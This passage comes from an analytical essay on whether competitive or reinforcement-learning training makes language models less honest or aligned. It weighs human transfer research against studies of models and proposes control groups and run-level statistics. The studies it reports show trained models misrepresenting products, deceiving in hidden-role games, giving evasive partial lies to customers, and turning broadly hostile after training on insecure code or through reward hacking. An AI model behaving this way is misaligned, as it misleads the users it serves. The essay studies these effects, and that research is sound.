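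All of these harms occurred within the trained task. The products were new, but the model was still writing pitches to win customers, and exaggeration can help win them. More than half of the 45 experiments on competition and moral behavior had the same limitation. One trained model advertised a smartwatch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention silicone, which could mislead shoppers. But the results don't show whether that model would also be less honest about the side effects of a medicine.

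Other studies find the same kind of harm. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to train several models on three social dilemmas, rewarding each player for its own payoff. They removed the name of the prisoner's dilemma and called its moves A and B, which makes the game harder to recognize. The models were cooperative at first but became greedy in all three games. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that refined their strategies in a bidding contest became more deceptive. In both studies, the players behaved worse in the same game that rewarded them for it, so neither result is a spillover.

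The training that Piche and colleagues used also isn't quite competitive. Each player is rewarded only for its own payoff and gains nothing from the other's loss, so the training encourages greed rather than trying to beat the other player. Economics lessons differ from tournaments in the same way.

### Equal training without rivalry

El and Zou compared their trained models with untrained ones. In research on chess and music lessons, that kind of comparison made skills seem to transfer when the gains probably came from attention and enthusiasm. Enthusiasm can't explain a model's results, but fine-tuning on any narrow set of examples might make a model more careless with facts or undo some of its earlier training. An active control would get the same amount of training without competition. For the sales pitches, a third copy of the model could learn from the same number of pitches, picked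 at random instead of by the customers. If that copy also misrepresented products more often than the untrained model, competition would not be the cause.

Choosing a control for games takes more thought. Piche and colleagues describe a variant of their training that rewards each player for the sum of everyone's payoffs. This removes the rivalry while keeping the games and the amount of training the same. But rewarding the sum teaches cooperation, so the comparison also needs a neutral group, like the people who played *Halo* alone.

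A better trial would therefore train three sets of copies. The first would earn its reward by beating an opponent, the second by reaching a fixed score, like the Ghanaian workers who had to assemble 40 pens, and the third by raising the joint score. Each set would play the same games for the same number of training steps. Researchers would then test all the copies on tasks increasingly unlike the games, ending with ordinary requests for help.

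### A model trained to win hidden-role games

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (November 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on three hidden-role games and tested for effects outside those games. In one of the games, *Werewolves*, two of the six players are secretly werewolves, and the others have to work out who they are and vote them out. The model first imitated turns from games that stronger models had won. It then went through reinforcement learning in which its reward depended only on whether its team won, apart from a penalty for unreadable moves. It played one seat, with copies of its earlier self as teammates, against a larger model, Gemma-3-27B.

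He and colleagues then tested the model on three hidden-role games it had never played. They also tested it on AI-LieDar, a set of 290 dialogues in which the model plays an assistant with a reason to hide bad news, such as a product's faulty zipper.

| | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | After 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins in the trained games | 33% | 57% | 81% | 86% |
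| Wins in the unseen games | 39% | 40% | 54% | 45% |
| Hidden players' speeches that accuse someone they know to be innocent | 17% | 22% | 34% | 40% |
| Hidden players' speeches that state a known falsehood | 20% | 13% | 8% | 7% |
| Assistant dialogues with an outright lie | 62% | 47% | 40% | 31% |
| Assistant dialogues with a partial lie | 22% | 27% | 39% | 45% |
| Truthful assistant dialogues | 16% | 26% | 21% | 24% |

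The players who had to find the hidden players improved most reliably. They shared what they knew, agreed on whom to vote for, and also did better against an opponent they had not trained against. After reinforcement learning, the hidden players won more often against Gemma, but their win rate against the new opponent stayed at 37.5 percent. The deception they learned seems to have worked only on the opponent they trained against.

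Much of the gain on unseen games was fragile. After 180 steps, the model playing a spy in the game *Resistance* won 52 of 60 games, but after 240 steps it won only 27. Some of its speech became incoherent. A player in *Chameleon* who had to guess the secret word announced, "I need to eat some cheese," and then guessed its own clue. The 54 percent in the table is also too favorable, because He and colleagues chose the 180-step checkpoint for its results on those same unseen games. A second run of the same training had fallen back to 38 percent by step 180. In ten further runs with a lighter version of the training, the average after 240 steps was 46 percent. A gain of about 6 points over imitation is therefore a fairer estimate than 15. On a wider set of 17 games, the training did not significantly change results in simple matrix games or bluffing games. This looks like near transfer with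 little far transfer.

Deception changed in form more than in amount. In the games, hidden players moved from statements that could be refuted from the record to accusations that couldn't. In the assistant dialogues, outright lies became less common and partial lies, such as evasive answers, became more common. The share of truthful answers after reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning, didn't differ significantly from the share after imitation. It's debatable whether the shift to evasion is an improvement, because a customer can sometimes check a false statement about a zipper but may never notice that the assistant avoided the question.

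These dialogues are more relevant to the worry than the sales pitches are, because nobody had rewarded the model for anything resembling customer service. They are still weak evidence about competition. The games reward lying in some roles, so the shift could come from practice at deception rather than from rivalry. No copy of the model received equal training without an opponent to beat. The dialogues also seem to come from a single training run.

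### Five training runs and 10,000 answers

The number of training runs matters because chance affects which attempts a model makes and what it learns from them, so two copies that go through the same training don't end up identical. A run is the equivalent of a school in Chile, because answers from the same run tend to resemble each other, as answers from students in the same school did.

Suppose researchers train five copies of a model to beat opponents and five copies in an equal amount of training without rivalry. Each copy then answers 2,000 prompts, which gives 10,000 answers for each kind of training. Suppose too that the correlation between answers from the same run is 0.1. The design effect is

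1 + (2,000 − 1) × 0.1 ≈ 201,

so the 10,000 answers provide about as much information as 10,000 / 201 ≈ 50 independent ones.

A researcher who overlooked this would calculate the standard error of the difference as √(2 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014 SD and find a difference of 0.04 SD convincing. The real standard error is about √(2 / 50) = 0.2 SD. With so few runs, the trial would reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 SD or more, five times the size of the Chilean effect.

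More prompts would barely help, but more runs would:

| Runs for each kind of training | Prompts per run | Answers | Effective number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 48 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 50 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 50 |
| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 196 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 917 |

The researchers would need about 110 runs for each kind of training to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD. That many runs would be affordable for a small model but not for the largest ones.

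The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and the ten lighter runs by He and colleagues suggest that the true value depends on the behavior. Win rates on unseen games had a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points across those runs. With 360 games per run, chance alone would produce about 2.6 points, so the correlation may be only about 0.002. Even then, 10,000 answers from five runs would count as only about 2,000 independent answers. Other behavior varied far more. Players in *Chameleon* gave away the secret word in 8 to 37 percent of their clues, depending on the run. That range implies a correlation of very roughly 0.05, and the 10,000 answers would then count as about 100. Dishonesty toward customers could vary as little as the win rate or as much as the clues, and researchers can find out only by training several copies.

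Repeating another part of the experiment doesn't solve this problem. El and Zou ran their check for harmful content three times and reported how much the results varied. That shows the check is consistent, but another round of training might have produced a model that writes differently.

The variation between training runs also matters to a developer. A school policy affects thousands of students, so its average effect matters most, but a developer usually releases one trained model to everyone. If training to win leaves the model unchanged in nine runs out of ten and makes it dishonest in the tenth, the developer has a one-in-ten chance of releasing a dishonest model to all its customers, even though the average effect is small.

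### Where the analogy fails

In some respects models are much easier to study than people. Researchers can copy a model exactly before training, so the groups start out identical and there is no selection effect to adjust for. The Chilean trial lost 81 percent of its students before the last survey, but a saved checkpoint answers every prompt and can answer the same one many times with no memory of having seen it. If a study of models cannot separate the effects of selection from those of training, the researchers usually chose a weak design or had no access to the earlier checkpoints.

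In other respects, the human results are too reassuring about language models. Weeks of memory training barely improved people's reasoning. But the same weights produce all of a model's answers, so training on one task changes the weights used for every other task, and there is clear evidence that this can affect how the model performs on them.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. A human parallel would be hard to find, since people who learn to write insecure code don't become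 hostile when discussing other subjects.

In the study's controls, copies trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did copies trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. The flaws alone were therefore not enough to cause the change. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picked up the apparent intent behind its answers, which in the harmful version was to deceive the user.

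If that is right, the effect of competitive training should depend on how the model wins. Winning by planning ahead may leave a model's attitude to other people unchanged, while winning by misleading them may change it considerably. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training a model on examples of cheating its reward system also led to broad misalignment. In the other direction, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits improves a model's behavior across other domains, much as practice under cooperative rules made people more generous to strangers.

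Models can pick up traits even from training data that seems meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a model became misaligned after training on number sequences produced by a misaligned model, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A person wouldn't become cruel by copying out numbers written by a cruel person, so checking the training material for bad examples protects a model less than it would protect a person.

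Emergent misalignment does resemble human learning in one way, which is that harmful answers were more common when the format of the question resembled the training, for example when the researchers asked for the answer as computer code. Detecting the problem may therefore require a test that resembles the training, but measuring how far it spreads also requires tests that differ from it.

Reassuring results from small models may also not hold for larger ones. Betley and colleagues found almost no emergent misalignment in weaker models, but about 20 percent in GPT-4o and about 50 percent in the newer GPT-4.1. The model whose honesty as an assistant barely changed after the hidden-role games was small, and a larger model might generalize more from the same training.

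The human evidence can also overstate the risk for language models. Grosch and colleagues suggested that winners feel entitled, and Breuer and colleagues suggested that losers are in a bad mood, but a model may have nothing that corresponds to either feeling. Damage from training may also be easier to repair in a model than in a person, because developers can keep training the model. In one of the model families that Liu and colleagues followed through seven stages, a later round of reinforcement learning on following instructions raised cooperation in both single decisions and repeated games. The model still cooperated less when it could see more of the past.
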